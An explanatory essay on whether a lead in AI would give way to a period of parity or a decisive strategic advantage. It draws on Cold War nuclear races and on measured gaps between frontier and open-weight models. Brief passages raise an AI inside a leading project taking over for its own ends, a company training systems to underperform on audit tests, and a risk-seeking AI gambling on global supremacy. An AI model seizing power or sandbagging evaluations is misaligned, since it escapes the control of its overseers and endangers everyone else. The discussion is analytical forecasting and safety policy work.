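# Whether a period of parity should be expected between early AI gains and a decisive advantage

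## What the question asks and how a lead is measured

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the world's most capable AI systems. At any moment one company has the best system and the others are some months behind. Researchers who study the strategic effects of AI disagree about how this will change as the systems grow more powerful. Suppose that one company completes a system that can do most of its research staff's work, and its nearest rival completes a comparable one eight months later. The two might stay rough equals for years, each improving its systems but neither able to impose its will on the other. Or the leading company (or the government that controls it) might use the eight months to extend its lead so far that nobody could resist it.

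A *lull* is an outcome in which rivals stay roughly equal, meaning a period after the early gains in AI capability when no actor has the power to override all the others or is about to get it. The *leader* is whoever has the most capable AI at a given time, and the *follower* is the nearest rival. Either can be a company or a state. An AI system, rather than any human, might also end up with the power to override everyone. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) worries mainly that an AI system inside the leading project could take over for its own ends.

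### Decisive strategic advantage

The power that would end a period of parity is usually called a *decisive strategic advantage*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on machines that surpass human intelligence. A project has this power if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", which requires far more than having the best product or the strongest army. How much more depends on the circumstances. According to the EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today, and domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction. A state with nuclear missiles can ruin a rival and still be unable to govern it or prevent its retaliation.

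Bostrom separated the question of whether a front-runner would get a decisive advantage from the question of whether it would use that advantage to suppress its competitors. Kokotajlo makes the same distinction: a project that had its AI under control might be able to take over the world but choose not to, or might use its power only to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects. A lull ends once a project is able to take over, whether or not it does, because everyone else then depends on its goodwill.

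A strong actor's restraint is therefore weak evidence about how strong it was. The United States alone had atomic bombs for some years after 1945 and did not try to rule the world. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant thought the country may have had a decisive advantage and not used it. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory, its army and most of its industry to Germany, and that losing a few cities would hardly have stopped it. We can't test which of them was right.

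A country could also come to dominate without using force. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) tentatively examines whether a country that leads in AI could outgrow all others until it produces more than 99 percent of the world's output, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a RAND report, the economist Tobias Sytsma describes a related condition in which better AI, wider use of it and reinvested profits reinforce one another until the follower can no longer contest the leader's position. If an advantage arises this way, the lull may end without anyone noticing.

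### A stall in progress and a balance of power

The question of parity concerns a lull in relative power, in which AI systems may be improving faster than ever, but rivals improve nearly in step and none of them can dominate. For example, if AI makes the scientists of two countries ten times as productive within the same year, both countries change greatly, but their relative power may stay the same. The word "lull" could also suggest a lull in AI progress, in which new systems are hardly better than old ones because the known methods have stopped yielding gains or because governments have agreed on a pause.

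A stall in the leader's progress can produce a balance of power by giving followers time to reach the same obstacle. This isn't guaranteed, because the leader may have gained enough before the stall to dominate anyway. If the stall comes from an agreement, one party may also secretly continue and gain a head start while the other waits.

Companies can also appear level in public when one is far ahead in private. Kokotajlo imagined that the leading AI companies would eventually "go quiet", hoarding their own discoveries while continuing to benefit from everyone else's published research. Outsiders comparing released products would then see parity even though one company had a much better system internally. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, accounts for this problem in its proposals for regulation. Its *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes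 that auditors see test results for internal models as well as released ones. It also warns that a company might train its systems to do badly on the tests, though it expects auditors could usually catch this. Level scores on public tests are therefore consistent with both real parity and the late stages of a race that one side has almost won in secret.

### Capability gap, calendar lag and catch-up time

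"Six months ahead" can mean several things. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, separates three measures that people often run together:

- The *capability gap* is the difference between leader and follower on some scale of capability at one moment.
- The *calendar lag* is the time since the leader was where the follower is now.
- The *catch-up time* is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped today.

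A hypothetical example shows how these measures differ. Suppose the leader scores 100 on a test, the follower scores 70, and both have been gaining five points a month. The capability gap is 30 points. The calendar lag is six months, because the leader passed 70 six months ago. If the leader halts, and the follower does all of its own research and can keep up its pace, the follower needs another six months to reach 100, so catch-up time equals calendar lag.

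Now suppose that only one of the follower's five monthly points comes from its own research. The other four come from *diffusion*, meaning what it gains by reading the leader's papers, copying its methods, buying its products, hiring its staff or stealing its files. Once the leader stops, there is less left to copy each month. If the copied gain shrinks in proportion to the gap, the follower is still about nine points behind after six months and gaining just over two points a month. It draws level after roughly twelve months (Gan gives a general formula for this case). The same follower is 30 points, six months or twelve months behind, depending on the measure.

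Something like this may be true of the United States and China. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, because much Chinese progress comes from American algorithms and from *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs. Both figures are the forecasters' judgement. Gan bases his main example on them, so his results don't independently confirm them.

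The measures can also diverge over time. If both rivals in the invented example speed up from five points a month to ten and the follower remains six months behind, the gap doubles from 30 points to 60 while the calendar lag stays the same. Whether the larger gap matters more depends on what the extra points let the leader do, which test scores don't show.

### Three durations

Whether parity persists depends mostly on how long a lead lasts compared with how long it takes to convert into decisive power. An actor with a better AI system still has to use it to design and manufacture weapons, find a way around nuclear deterrence, or grow an economy. If that takes three years and the follower has an equivalent system after one, the follower has two years to prepare its defence. But a one-year lead is more than enough if the conversion takes only three months.

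Whether a company can convert a lead into a decisive advantage depends on how long its rival lacks the particular capability that would let it resist. This period can be much shorter than the time the company spends in first place. A company can stay in front for a decade without ever being more than six months ahead, and its rival may never lack that capability for any significant length of time.

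The leader's advantage may also be far smaller than a decisive advantage requires. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) imagine AI progress as a series of numbered capability levels. Advocates of racing tend to assume that reaching some level gives a system's owner power over everyone below it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it equally plausible that the owner of a level-30 system would dominate a rival at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. Nuclear weapons increase the lead required. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), even an AI far beyond human ability would have trouble disabling a rival's arsenal before the rival noticed and intervened.

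In one of Gan's simulations, two countries agree to pause for 36 months, but the follower secretly continues and overtakes the leader, which waits out the whole term. After restarting, the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6, because the follower's own research is slow and, once ahead, it has nobody left to copy. Gan still counts the overtaking as a strategic loss. He acknowledges that this assumes a temporary lead can be used while it lasts, and that it would not be a loss if all that mattered was which country reaches that level first.

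The remaining duration is how long a leader can slow down before a rival overtakes it. Deliberately developing AI more slowly than one could, or halting entirely, is called *pacing*. A leader whose rival needs a year to catch up could spend part of that year on safety research or on securing its systems against theft. If the rival needed only two months, the leader could do very little. Slowing down also affects the other two durations because it narrows the gap, making the present leader less likely to dominate and bringing forward the time when someone else takes the lead.

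### Why informed people expect opposite things

Those who expect no period of parity, or a very short one, base their view on an *intelligence explosion*, self-reinforcing progress in which AI systems speed up the research that improves them. The leader reaches this stage first, so its research accelerates before the follower's does. Bostrom argued that if the transition from human-level to vastly superhuman AI takes days or weeks, the leading project will almost certainly finish before the next one begins. If it takes many years or decades, several projects will be making the transition at once, and probably none will have an overwhelming lead. He thought either result was possible at speeds in between. He added that a leader's discoveries might become harder to copy as its lead grew, because a follower with older technology could not use them, and that an AI has no disgruntled employees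 for competitors to hire away.

On the opposing view, knowledge leaks, and fastest from whoever is in front. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, gives the example of Google, which developed the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and published it in 2017, after which the much smaller OpenAI used it to take the lead. According to Forethought, even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, with a graph of how performance rose with computing power, made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI companies cannot at present keep a determined state from stealing their models, and that a country facing subjugation might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Weaker rivals can also ally against the strongest, as states have often done.

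The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher often cited for the gradual view, agreed in the 2014 reading group that very fast change could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Without such fast change, he saw little reason to think AI exceptional. Kokotajlo argues that even gradual progress leaves a substantial chance of one project getting far enough ahead. So they disagree about how fast research accelerates compared with how fast its results spread, and about how soon rivals notice and react. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a very fast climb in AI capabilities might catch China unawares and a very slow one might give the United States no decisive advantage, while a climb of months to years probably leaves China time to respond.

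Neither side has direct evidence of what would happen. The examples of diffusion come from years when people did the research and companies had reasons to publish and sell, and a leader bent on domination could behave differently. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. The explosion is an inference about a process nobody has yet seen run its course.

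### What different kinds of evidence can contribute

Earlier technology races show how long leads lasted when a rival badly wanted to catch up, and occasionally what the leader did in the meantime, though none of those technologies could take over the research on its own successor. Measurements of AI leads are more directly relevant, but they mostly cover released models and record test scores rather than power.

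Nobody has turned an AI lead into world domination, so there is no record of how long it takes. Estimates have to rely on strategic arguments from military and colonial history, which makes them loose. Growth simulations can show which combinations of assumptions make a lead fade and which make it compound. Sytsma's model produces both outcomes, and it assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and stays under human control. Game theory can help analyse choices, such as whether two governments would keep to a pause that each could gain by breaking. Its answers depend on how much each side values survival and control, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values he assigns to them.

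The conduct of AI developers and governments in 2026 is another kind of evidence, because some slowed down to their own disadvantage. The record is short, and none of the systems involved gave anyone a decisive advantage. Studies of inspection and detection are relevant to whether a lead could stay hidden and whether a rival would learn of it in time to respond.

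## How long leads lasted in earlier technology races

The closest precedents for a contest over AI are the races between the United States and the Soviet Union for new bombs, rockets and satellites. Both governments thought these technologies vital and spent heavily on them, and the loser usually had the same technology within about five years. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed six such races and concluded that lags of a few months to a few years were typical. The table compares the lags he gave for five of the technologies with the dates of the events.

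| Technology and milestone | First | Second | Lag | Bostrom's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb, first test | United States, 16 July 1945 | Soviet Union, 29 August 1949 | 49 months | 49 months |
| Thermonuclear bomb, if the layered Soviet design counts | United States, 1 November 1952 | Soviet Union, 12 August 1953 | 9 months | none given |
| Thermonuclear bomb, two-stage design | United States, 1 November 1952 | Soviet Union, 22 November 1955 | 37 months | 36 months |
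| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, 4 October 1957 | United States, 31 January 1958 | 4 months | 4 months |
| Intercontinental missile, first long-range flight | Soviet Union, 21 August 1957 | United States, 28 November 1958 | 15 months | none given |
| Intercontinental missile, in service | United States, September 1959 | Soviet Union, January 1960 | 4 months | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads, in service | United States, June 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | about 5 years | 60 months |

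The dates support Bostrom's figures, but some of the lags depend heavily on what counts as the same achievement. His table dates the Soviet thermonuclear bomb to 1953, which would make the lag nine months. That bomb had layers of fusion fuel around a fission core and drew most of its energy from fission. His figure of 36 months fits only the test of November 1955, which he calls the first "true" Soviet fusion bomb. For intercontinental missiles, the definition also determines which country was first. The Soviet Union flew one 15 months before the United States did, but the United States had its missiles in service a few months before the Soviet Union.

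Bostrom gives a lag of one month for the remaining race, to put a person in space. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961, and Alan Shepard made a fifteen-minute suborbital flight in May. No American orbited the Earth until ten months after Gagarin did.

Short lags like these can occur when rivals work in parallel, without any quick copying. The United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union because both had been working on rockets and satellites for years and happened to finish close together. The fission bomb is a better guide to how long a follower needs, since the Soviet project was still small when the first American bomb exploded.

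### How the Soviet Union caught up

The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that the bomb is something of a natural experiment, because all five major powers of the Second World War tried to build one. The basic idea spread almost at once. Physicists learned of nuclear fission in January 1939, and within about a week three of them had independently seen that it might sustain a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, who had thought of chain reactions years earlier, urged his colleagues to keep quiet, but a French team published its measurements anyway. By the end of April, German officials had held a secret meeting on the subject.

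Political commitment spread much more slowly. Even the American project spent three years under a badly run committee with little money. British scientists, who were ahead on theory, sent the committee their best report, but its head filed it without showing it to his own scientists. Once the government fully committed, it spent more than a hundred times as much in three years as it had in the previous three. The Soviet Union gave its project a much lower priority after the German invasion of 1941, and in 1943 it had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff.

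Stalin ordered a crash programme after Hiroshima, and his scientists tested a bomb four years later. The United States had taken about as long from its own decision to build one, even though the Soviets started out knowing far more because their spies had penetrated the American and British projects. One reason the Soviets were no faster was a shortage of uranium. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade ore. According to the head of the Soviet programme, uranium found in defeated Germany brought forward his first plutonium reactor by about a year. Ord adds that low-grade ore is too common for anyone to control the supply in the long run. The American lead therefore rested more on materials and industry than on secrets, and control of materials could delay the Soviets only for a limited time.

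### What the American monopoly consisted of

The United States had very few bombs in the first years of its nuclear monopoly. The American figures below are declassified official counts, and the Soviet figures are outside estimates. Other published counts of the American stockpile are somewhat higher, at more than 200 bombs in 1949.

| Year | American nuclear weapons | Soviet nuclear weapons (estimated) |
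|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | about 200 |
| 1962 | 25,540 | about 3,300 |

Using the bombs would have been difficult too. The early ones weighed about four and a half tonnes, and a crew of 39 needed more than two days to assemble one. In 1948 only about thirty American bombers could carry them. All were stationed at one base in New Mexico, and they would have needed other countries' airfields to reach most Soviet targets. President Truman kept the weapons in civilian custody in peacetime, and few people in government knew how many existed. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not by itself defeat the Soviet Union.

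Meanwhile the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe. Avey's *Tempting Fate* (2019), a study of why states without nuclear weapons confront nuclear-armed states, therefore rates the conventional balance between the United States and the Soviet Union as roughly even. The United States was richer and hard to attack, but American planners feared that a Soviet Union in control of Europe's industry could eventually threaten the United States itself.

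Some American officials also overestimated how long the monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, had advised in 1944 that a capable rival could catch up in three or four years. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union would need about twenty, partly because he believed it lacked good uranium. In July 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1950 the earliest possible one. The first Soviet test came eight weeks later.

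### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly, on conditions. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material, and would inspect the rest. No country could use its veto in the Security Council to escape punishment for a violation. Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

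The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing stocks, all of which were American, and then negotiate controls. Each government asked the other to take the larger risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and halt its own project while the United States still had bombs, and the Soviet government expected other members to outvote it in the new authority. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb in secret. The commission approved the American plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan couldn't get past a Soviet veto in the Security Council.

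The sincerity of the offer is hard to judge, because the United States would have kept its lead until the last stage. Even after that, American scientists would have known how to build a bomb and Soviet scientists would not. If the agreement had then collapsed, the United States would have restarted well ahead. The United States was therefore giving up less than it appeared to, and the Soviet Union had less reason to accept.

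### What the monopoly bought

Soviet leaders dismissed the bomb in public but took it seriously. In Avey's account, the diplomat Andrei Gromyko recalled that the General Staff feared what even ten or fifteen bombs could do to Soviet cities and industry. Stalin improved his air defences, and his government campaigned abroad against nuclear weapons to make their use more embarrassing for the United States. After the Soviet test in 1949, Stalin said that the United States might have attacked if the test had come a year or eighteen months later.

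The Soviet Union gave way in several early disputes. It dropped its request for an occupation zone in Japan, withdrew its troops from Iran, and stopped pressing for a share of control over the straits to the Black Sea after Turkey refused. But when the Western powers began to create a West German state, Stalin cut the road, rail and river routes between western Germany and the western sectors of Berlin. The blockade began in June 1948 and lasted almost a year, while American and British aircraft supplied the city. The United States announced that it was sending sixty B-29 bombers to Britain. None could carry an atomic bomb, and Soviet leaders probably knew it.

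Even then, Stalin limited the confrontation. His forces did not jam the radars that guided the airlift, and Soviet officials continued to help manage air traffic over Berlin. When the blockade failed, he accepted a political defeat. Avey sees this as the caution that a strong state without nuclear weapons needs when it faces a nuclear power, because the threat it poses gives the nuclear power a reason to use its weapons. He acknowledges that no document ties particular Soviet decisions in the crisis to the American bomb. He shares the historian David Holloway's judgement that the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union slower to use force and less willing to compromise for fear of looking weak.

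Later conflicts fit this pattern. Avey counts sixteen wars between 1945 and 2010 in which only one side had nuclear weapons, and nineteen in which neither side did. These totals are weak evidence of how well nuclear weapons deter in general, because there are far more pairs of countries in which neither has them, but they show that being the only side with nuclear weapons has often failed to prevent a war. For example, China, which had no nuclear weapons, attacked American troops in Korea in the autumn of 1950, and the United States used none of its roughly 300.

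### Preventive war and the reasons for restraint

Some people wanted the United States to use its advantage before it disappeared. The mathematician John von Neumann expected the Soviet Union to get the bomb soon and thought a nuclear war would then be inevitable. According to a forum discussion titled *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, he recommended striking Moscow first. For a few years, the philosopher Bertrand Russell seems to have favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept the Baruch Plan. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, publicly proposed starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, but the State Department disowned his speech.

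By then the monopoly was over. The idea probably had so little urgency inside the government before 1949 partly because officials thought they had several more years. A leader that overestimates its lead may not notice that its best opportunity is passing.

The chapter *NSC-68* in *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the official Paul Nitze, describes how Truman asked in January 1950 for a review of American aims in light of the Soviet bomb. The resulting policy paper considered and rejected preventive war. It reasoned that an atomic attack alone would probably not force a surrender, and that the Soviet army could still seize most of Europe and Asia. It also reasoned that many Americans would find a surprise attack morally repugnant.

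The United States may have held back because it could not win without heavy losses, or because it did not want to start a preventive war. If the first reason explained its restraint, that restraint should have weakened as its arsenal grew, but it lasted. In 1953, with more than a thousand weapons available, President Eisenhower wondered in a memorandum whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the most favourable moment. By early 1955, his government's official policy had ruled out preventive war.

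This test suggests, though not conclusively, that the United States chose not to use its nuclear lead to conquer the Soviet Union. The doubt remains because attacking did not become less dangerous as fast as the American arsenal grew. The Soviet Union was building its own bombs, and Western Europe was within their range. Inability is enough to explain American restraint before 1949, since a country with thirteen unassembled bombs could not have conquered the Soviet Union without losses its people would have found unacceptable. Choice has to explain more of the restraint in the early 1950s.

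Truman and Eisenhower declined to start a war, but they did not rule out using nuclear weapons in one. The United States had already used them twice against Japan. In September 1948 Truman approved a policy that the country must be ready to use atomic weapons in a war, and he told his Secretary of Defense that he would order their use if he had to.

Whether a future leader would behave the same way depends partly on its attitude to risk. A participant in KatjaGrace's reading group imagined an attack that could end in global supremacy or destruction, with a 50% chance of each. He thought that the United States of the 1940s would probably have refused this gamble, but that an AI with very large ambitions and no aversion to risk might accept it.

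A follower also cannot count on the leading country's restraint. The historian Niall Ferguson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), calls American self-restraint a striking feature of the late 1940s. He compares those years to the months in 2026 when American companies had AI models exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems and China did not, though he admits the analogy is imperfect. Ferguson argues that China might act first unless its leader trusts the United States to hold back again, perhaps by taking control of the sea around Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. If he is right, a period of parity could end violently even if the leading country has no intention of attacking.

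### Why the first test is a poor marker

The US monopoly on atomic bombs ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the first American test. The American lead in usable weapons kept growing after that. The United States had 170 bombs when the Soviet Union had one, and in 1955 it had about 2,200 more than the Soviet Union, along with far better means of delivering them. If the United States could ever have destroyed the Soviet Union and survived largely unharmed, it was probably in the early 1950s, after the monopoly had ended.

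Analysts disagree about whether that superiority was worth much. Avey reports several studies that found it was. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig, for example, finds that states with larger nuclear arsenals than their opponents tend to win crises. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues instead that a country needs enough weapons to retaliate after any attack, and that having more provokes its rivals without making it any safer. According to the Stimson Center, no American president who actually faced the prospect of nuclear war believed dominance was achievable.

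The two findings are compatible, because a larger arsenal can help a country win a dispute over Berlin or Cuba without letting it dictate terms to the other superpower. The Stimson Center's historical claim is also about what presidents believed, and they may have been too cautious. But a president who thinks he cannot win without unacceptable losses is unlikely to try, so his belief protects the other side about as much as a real inability to win would.

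The first nuclear tests came too early to mark either the start or the end of decisive power. The United States took years to turn a working device into a force that could threaten a whole country, and the Soviet Union took years to turn its own device into a reliable means of retaliation. The overlap between these two build-ups limited American power.

### Why rivals can copy some technologies and not others

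A follower that knows an innovation is possible may still lack the money or the organisation to adopt it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money each unit costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. He tests this with statistics and with case studies of aircraft carriers, battle fleets, nuclear weapons and suicide bombing. Carriers require both money and reorganisation, and few navies have operated them well. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require less change in existing forces, so a rich state that wants them can usually get them. Suicide bombing costs little, but older militant groups with settled methods tended not to adopt it, while newer groups did.

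In a 2019 article in *International Security*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli ask whether copying has become harder over time by comparing two attempts to catch up. Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made older ones obsolete, in 1906, and Germany had comparable ships in service within about three years. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005, but China's answer, the J-20, followed only in 2017, despite extensive cyber-espionage. Gilli and Gilli judge that the J-20 still fell short. They attribute the difference to complexity. A modern fighter has so many interacting parts that much of the knowledge needed to build one lies in the experience of teams, which cyber-espionage cannot capture.

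Two cases a century apart can illustrate this argument but hardly prove it, since Imperial Germany and modern China differ in much besides the complexity of what they copied. The argument also applies only partly to AI. Someone who steals a fighter's blueprints still has to learn to build the aircraft, but the stolen files of a trained AI model are a working model for anyone with the computers to run it. The thief may still lack the experience needed to train the next model, so a follower could catch up through a single theft and then fall behind again.

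The largest shifts in national power came more slowly and owed less to invention. Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of technology and international politics, compared earlier industrial revolutions and found that the countries that rose were those that spread new technologies through their whole economies, rather than those that pioneered new industries (Stanford HAI interview, *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race*, 2022). Britain, for example, developed a cheap way to make wrought iron in the late 1700s, but the main benefit came only after about 1815, when iron machines had spread through other industries.

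Ding's strongest case is the United States between 1870 and 1914. Britain, France and Germany led in science and built sophisticated machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal parts, but American firms used such tools in far more industries. Ding attributes this to the supply of engineers. New public universities and technical institutes trained many of them and kept them in contact with industry. Britain trained too few, and Germany trained many but taught them theory that factories could not readily use.

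In January 2022, Ding expected from this history that AI would take perhaps four decades to show up in national productivity, which would leave a follower plenty of time to catch up. His estimate assumes that AI will spread at the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies. A shortage of trained engineers held Britain back, so an AI system that could do their work might spread much faster.

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that Thomas Edison may have won the race for electricity, but he only became rich, and every developed country now has electricity. Alexander also says that electricity did not especially benefit America, whereas Ding thinks wide adoption of machine tools made the United States the leading economic power. Neither claims that the inventor's head start gave anyone control over other countries. Alexander limits his comparison to AI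 as an ordinary transformative technology, so it doesn't cover an intelligence explosion.

### Races missing from the record

The table of lags leaves out every race that only one side finished, so it probably makes followers look faster than they generally are. Germany and Japan, for example, both started work on an atomic bomb and never built one. If the war had gone on without a Soviet project, the American monopoly could have lasted much longer than four years.

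Some races hardly existed, because one side greatly overestimated the other. The forum essay *Are you really in a race?* describes how many scientists joined the American bomb project because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first and have a monopoly. The fear was reasonable, since German scientists had been the first to split the uranium atom, but the German project never came close to building a bomb. The essay compares this with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, although the United States was in fact ahead. Governments that misjudge who is leading may race when they could safely slow down.

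Other leads stayed hidden. Bostrom's example is the mathematics behind modern encryption, which academics published in 1976 and 1978. British government cryptographers had discovered it in the early 1970s and kept it secret. Their work required no factories or test explosions that a rival might have noticed. Bostrom thinks such mathematical discoveries may be more like AI than bombs and rockets are. However, training a leading AI model now takes very large data centres.

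The table also has only seven cases, and they are closely related. The same two governments competed in every race, and the missiles, satellites and crewed spacecraft all depended on the same rockets, so the table contains perhaps two or three independent examples.

The most serious difference from AI is that an atomic bomb could not design its own successor, and each new bomb needed more uranium or plutonium. The United States spent the late 1940s building weapons one at a time, and this slow production gave the Soviet Union much of the time it needed to catch up. Within hours, a company can copy a finished AI model onto every suitable computer it has.

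In an example from Bostrom, an AI project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the point where the system does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach vastly superhuman ability. A rival six months behind would still be three months short of the self-improvement stage when the leader finished. In the atomic race, a six-month lead would have given the leader a handful of extra bombs.

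## How long AI leads have lasted so far

The best released AI model has usually held the top position for less than two months. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the American companies with the highest-scoring models, often overtake one another. Chinese developers have been roughly half a year behind.

### Who has held the top place

Many of the figures rest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with which the research organisation Epoch AI puts language models on a single scale. A benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) is useful for only a few years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones solve nearly all of it. Epoch AI therefore links many benchmarks through the models that have taken more than one. If one model has taken tests A and B, and another has taken B and C, their results on B help show how hard A is compared with C. A statistical fit across all the results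 then gives each model a capability *C*, and each test a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability on Epoch AI's index equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent on that test. Epoch AI set the index's arbitrary scale by placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and old scores move slightly whenever it adds results. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, measured by how long the task takes a person.

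OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch AI's count of the changes in leader. After Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times by mid-2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

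This count includes cases where a company replaced its own best model. In figures Epoch AI published in May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.7 in March, and the company's GPT-5.5 passed it seven weeks later with 158.2. Some differences are also too small to measure. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 153.7 in December, but the uncertainty around each score ran from about 151 to 161, so the scores don't show which was better. The seven-week figure therefore exaggerates how often one company lost a real lead to another, but it does show that several companies were close enough for an ordinary new release to change their ranking.

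### How far behind open-weight models are

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them. The best American models are closed, and their developers keep the files private. Researchers therefore often use the gap between open and closed models as a rough guide to the gap between the two countries.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best models of any kind, on average, between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model then available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. This is a generous standard, and the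 lag grew to six months when Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright. An earlier study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

Both figures may be too low, because developers can tune their models to well-known public tests, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also points out that private benchmarks may overstate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

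The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave two Chinese models 70 short hacking tasks and several longer simulated attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, did about as well as a Claude model released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a Claude model almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4 Pro did worse in that attack than a seven-month-old model that was not the best available even at its release, so V4 Pro's lag on long attacks was probably more than seven months.

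Matching an old model does not show how soon a follower will match the newest one. In April 2026, before GLM-5.2 came out, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. The same problem appears on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, where GLM-5.2 matched an OpenAI model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model was already nine points ahead (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*).

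Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was an early test that July of whether Chinese developers could repeat the April jumps. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it tied one of OpenAI's best models in Arena's ranking of text models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found much weaker results in hacking. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. When asked for working attacks on 41 known flaws in a web browser's code, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times.

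In October, Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, was still six to seven months behind in hacking, according to Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models*. A model that far behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

### Converting months into points

A follower's lag can shorten without its gap in capability shrinking if progress speeds up. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. At 15 points a year, a follower four months behind is 5 points behind.

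If progress then doubles to 30 points a year for both sides and the follower stays 5 points behind, the lag falls from four months to two, because the leader now covers those 5 points in two months. The difference in capability has not changed, though the shorter lag could easily be reported as the follower catching up. A follower that remained four months behind would now be 10 points behind. If 5 points still meant a doubling in task length, the leader's model could complete tasks four times as long as the follower's, compared with twice as long before.

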